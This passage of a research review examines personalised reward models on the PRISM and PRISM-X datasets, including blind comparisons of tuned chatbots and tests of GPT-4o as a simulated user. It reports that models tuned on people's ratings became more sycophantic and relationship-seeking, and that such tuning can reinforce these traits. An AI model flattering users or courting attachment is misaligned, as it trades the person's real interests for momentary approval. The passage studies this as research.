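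To test whether the method could find personal preferences at all, Eldagla and colleagues replaced whatever preference the PRISM comparisons contained along one direction of the embeddings with an artificial one, in which two groups of users wanted opposite things. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. However, the planted preference was very strong, shifting each comparison by half the typical distance between two answers. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and a difference spread evenly over all of them has only about 1/64 of its length along any one, so the planted signal was about 30 times as large as such a difference would produce. The test therefore makes a strong, simple split among PRISM users unlikely, but Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the method could have missed subtler differences.

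They also found a fault that had inflated earlier results. The released code for LoRe stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the model saw brackets and quotation marks around only the rejected answers. A model could therefore pick the preferred answer by its punctuation. When both were formatted the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%. A generalisation bound would not have revealed the fault, because the test pairs had it too.

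Yu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each person by fitting a small set of extra weights to that person's comparisons. Starting from three different language models, this gave accuracies of 54.8%, 58.9% and 49.6% on PRISM. The same language models did better, at 57.2%, 59.3% and 54.8%, when they were given the person's earlier choices in the prompt instead. One would expect this when fitting a large model to about 16 comparisons.

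Their own method, EXACT, reached about 66% with all three. It describes each past choice with three labels from a list of 42, such as "concise" or "formal", and for a new prompt it uses the labels from the most similar past prompt. These figures are uncertain because each of the three draws contained only ten users, with about four test pairs each. Chance alone should make a draw's average vary by seven or eight percentage points, yet the reported standard deviations on PRISM are about one point or less. The team also split the data by pair although some prompts recur, so EXACT could sometimes retrieve a test prompt from the training data, and accuracy on new prompts may be lower.

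### Four chatbots, judged blind

PRISM-X asks whether people like what a personal model produces. Each participant talked to four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- the same model tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings
- the same model tuned on everyone's ratings with a personal component for each participant
- an untuned Llama model whose prompt described the participant, either by demographics alone or with a summary of their earlier preferences as well

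The personal component resembles the shared features with personal weights that other researchers use in reward models. Ten shared components are common to everyone, and each participant has ten weights that mix them into a signal placed in front of the prompt. None of the four systems uses a separate reward model. Kirk and colleagues tuned the language model directly on comparisons with direct preference optimisation, which treats

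$$r_u(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_u(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. Here $\pi_u$ is the model tuned for person $u$, and $\beta$, which they set to 0.5, controls how far it departs from the base model. If tuning doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, the rewards differ by $0.5\ln 4\approx0.69$, and the model predicts that the person prefers the first answer 67% of the time.

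The experiment tests reward models only indirectly, because participants judged the tuned model's text. Their judgements depend both on whether the implicit reward was right and on how far tuning moved the text towards it. A reward model could predict someone's choices better than a pooled one and still make little difference to the answers.

Participants held one round of conversations in each of four domains: a free topic, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had covered only the first three. In each round, participants typed an opening prompt and chose the best of four chatbots' answers. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes in total before ranking and rating them. They also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10, although no money changed hands.

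| Model | First choice | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personal prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one in the new domain and the old ones. Answers were less popular when the prompt included a description of the participant. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and did not optimise the prompts, so this may not apply to leading commercial systems.

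### How much of the gain was personal

The personally tuned model scored 1.46 points more than the pooled one on the 100-point scale, so about three-quarters of its advantage over the generic model came from tuning on everyone's ratings. This difference is small, since ratings by the same participant varied with a standard deviation of about 22 points even after accounting for the model, the domain and technical errors. The difference between the two models was statistically significant in ratings but not in final rankings, and in first choices it fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

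The size of the rating gap also depends on how the analysis handles technical failures. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message instead of an answer, and the pooled model failed more often than the others.

| Treatment of errors | Personal minus pooled rating |
|---|---|
| Statistical adjustment (main analysis) | 1.45 |
| Leave out conversations with errors | 0.90 |
| Leave out every round with an error | 0.68 |
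| Leave out every participant who saw an error | 0.41 |

In the last two rows, the margin of error on each model's advantage over the generic one is about 1.4 or 1.5 points, so these data are compatible with no difference in ratings between the tuned models. The difference in first choices is more robust, as the odds of choosing the personal model were 11–13% higher than for the pooled model whether or not the analysis excluded rounds or participants with errors.

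Even this difference may not come from the participants' own ratings, because the two tuned models were also trained differently. The personal one learned a generic version and many individual versions together. PRISM-X did not ask participants to judge the model with somebody else's weights as well as their own, which would be needed to isolate the effect of their ratings. Eldagla and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested each user's reward direction on other users.

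### What the ratings rewarded

Length explains much of the first-choice result. The odds that participants chose an answer were 1.57 times as high for each additional 100 characters. Opening answers averaged about 355 characters for the tuned models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. At that rate, length alone would give the tuned models 1.25 times the generic model's odds, and the prompted model 0.82 times. The actual ratios were 1.46 for the personal model, 1.31 for the pooled one and 0.80 for the prompted one. Length does not explain the difference between the two tuned models, because their answers were about equally long.

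Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score every conversation for several traits from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. After adjustment for length, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, each point of sycophancy with 2.3 and each point of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying each trait's score difference by its associated rating increase gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. On this rough breakdown, specificity, which users would probably endorse, accounts for about a third of the tuned models' average advantage of about 6.9 points over the other two, and sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account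 for about a quarter. These are correlations, so they do not establish what caused the ratings.

The sycophancy is a problem for anyone who treats such ratings as a person's priorities. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she plans to leave her job. One answer congratulates her, and another points out that she has not mentioned savings. She may rate the congratulations higher at the time but be grateful for the other answer a year later. A reward model trained on her immediate ratings could predict them perfectly and still steer the chatbot away from the answer that serves her better.

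PRISM-X cannot measure such effects because each judgement concerned a conversation of a few minutes, even though the surveys were two years apart. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to help others and repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment. They argue that tuning on quick judgements can reinforce sycophancy and relationship-seeking, because the answers people approve of become training data for the next model.

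Participants addressed the chatbot they ranked or rated best first, or wrote to it most, in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with about 25% by chance, whereas their ratings and stated prices picked the same top model 72% of the time. A system that learned from attention would therefore learn something quite different from one that learned from ratings, and neither measure is obviously the right one. People may write more to a chatbot because they enjoy it, or because it has misunderstood them. Participants rated methods based on explicit judgements and stated preferences as more acceptable (74 out of 100 on average) than methods that infer preferences from such things as demographics and chat history (52).

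### Did people's preferences change?

The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed participants the statements they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Just under half edited the text, mostly lightly. A wish for personalised guidance was the only theme that became significantly more common.

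This is good evidence that people's general principles lasted, but weaker evidence that their choices did. Seeing their own words may make people more likely to agree with them, and someone who wants factual, polite answers could still prefer either of two answers that fit that description. PRISM-X did not repeat the 2023 comparisons, so it cannot show how many of those choices people would now reverse.

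Researchers who study changing preferences on PRISM have had to simulate the changes. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) artificially shifted some users' preferences and tested a method that becomes less certain only about the features on which its predictions have gone wrong. With moderate shifts, the method did 4 percentage points better than a system that always picked the answer with the highest predicted score. The two did about equally well when preferences were stable. Such a method may be a useful safeguard, but PRISM-X gives little reason to expect shifts as large as the artificial ones.

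### Simulated participants

Asking real people is slow and expensive, so many developers of personal reward models test them on language models that simulate users. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and statement of preferences. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations with the chatbots before ranking them. The benchmark is how well a participant's own ratings matched the ranking they gave in the same round. The last column is calculated from the rank correlations that Kirk and colleagues report.

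| Source of the ranking | Same top choice as the participant | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 78.5% |

Averaged over participants, the simulations' estimates of the four chatbots' popularity correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or more. But there were only four chatbots, and GPT-4o favoured longer answers about as much as people did, which may be enough to reproduce most of the order. The version given the real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the personal one, so a developer who relied on it would have drawn the opposite conclusion about personal tuning from the one the human data supported.

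Training a stakeholder's reward model on simulated labels gives it a different target from the stakeholder's own preferences. When GPT-4o labels the pairs, 39% of the labels contradict the participant's own ranking, even in the easier version. These errors are not independent coin flips, which a developer could offset with roughly twenty times as many labels. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the chatbot listed first as best 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time. Shuffling the order keeps this bias from favouring any one chatbot, but the bias still adds noise. Errors in how GPT-4o represents the person would remain even with shuffling and extra labels.

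Simulated users also tended to discuss general policy debates such as universal basic income, while only the human participants raised certain sensitive topics, including abortion and immigration to the UK. Simulated users resembled one another much more than real users did, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing, so a dataset built from them would understate the differences between people that individual reward models are meant to capture. They also flattered the chatbots far more, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy, compared with 1.2 for people. In real conversations, more sycophancy on one side predicted slightly more on the other at the next turn. With simulated users, the chatbots became less sycophantic after a flattering message, so a simulated test could miss the escalation that occurs with people.

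GPT-4o was an old model by the time the study appeared, and Kirk and colleagues point to newer simulators trained to imitate real users. These may do better, but developers would need to check them against real people's individual answers, because a simulator can get averages right and still predict individuals poorly.

### Why the personal gain is small

With about 20 comparisons per person, estimation error could easily hide real differences in taste. Some evidence for this comes from Cai and colleagues, who also tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts. With the same embeddings, its advantage over the pooled model was 0.5 percentage points on PRISM and 1.0 on the summaries, where each annotator in the training group gave 100 training comparisons. With 150 comparisons, the advantage was 1.2 points. But Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personalisation on Community Alignment,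 where their 200 users had a median of 225 comparisons, even among the 37 users with at least 250. More answers of the same kind may therefore not be enough.

Shared tastes explain why pooling works so well. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared model to each, the first half's model predicted 67.0% of the second half's answers, almost as many as the second half's own model (67.2%). Pooled tuning can also pick up some individual differences through the prompt. If people who ask about religion tend to want a different style of answer from people who ask about politics, a pooled model can learn both styles without knowing who is asking. Shared tastes don't account for the remaining third of the answers. Some of that third is noise that no model could predict, as the kidney surveys showed. But PRISM-X participants' ratings and rankings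 put 78.5% of pairs in the same order, which suggests that people agree with themselves more often than current models predict their answers, although the 78.5% is for whole conversations rather than single answers.

The methods may be at fault. Most of these reward models use embeddings from a model trained on general preferences, and those embeddings may lack the features on which people differ. A single set of weights per user may also be too simple. Yu and colleagues give examples of users who prefer a terse, neutral answer to one prompt and a fuller narrative to another. Their experiments had very few users, but choosing labels by prompt similarity worked better than using one set of labels per user. In PRISM-X, the chatbots had instructions to answer in about 50 words, which left little room for a personal style.

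The most likely explanation combines the last two: people agree on much of what makes a short answer good, and current methods miss much of where they differ. Scarce data probably makes the problem worse on PRISM. A dataset in which many people each judged several hundred of the same answers would help separate these causes, because it would show directly where people disagree and whether a model with enough feedback can predict those disagreements.
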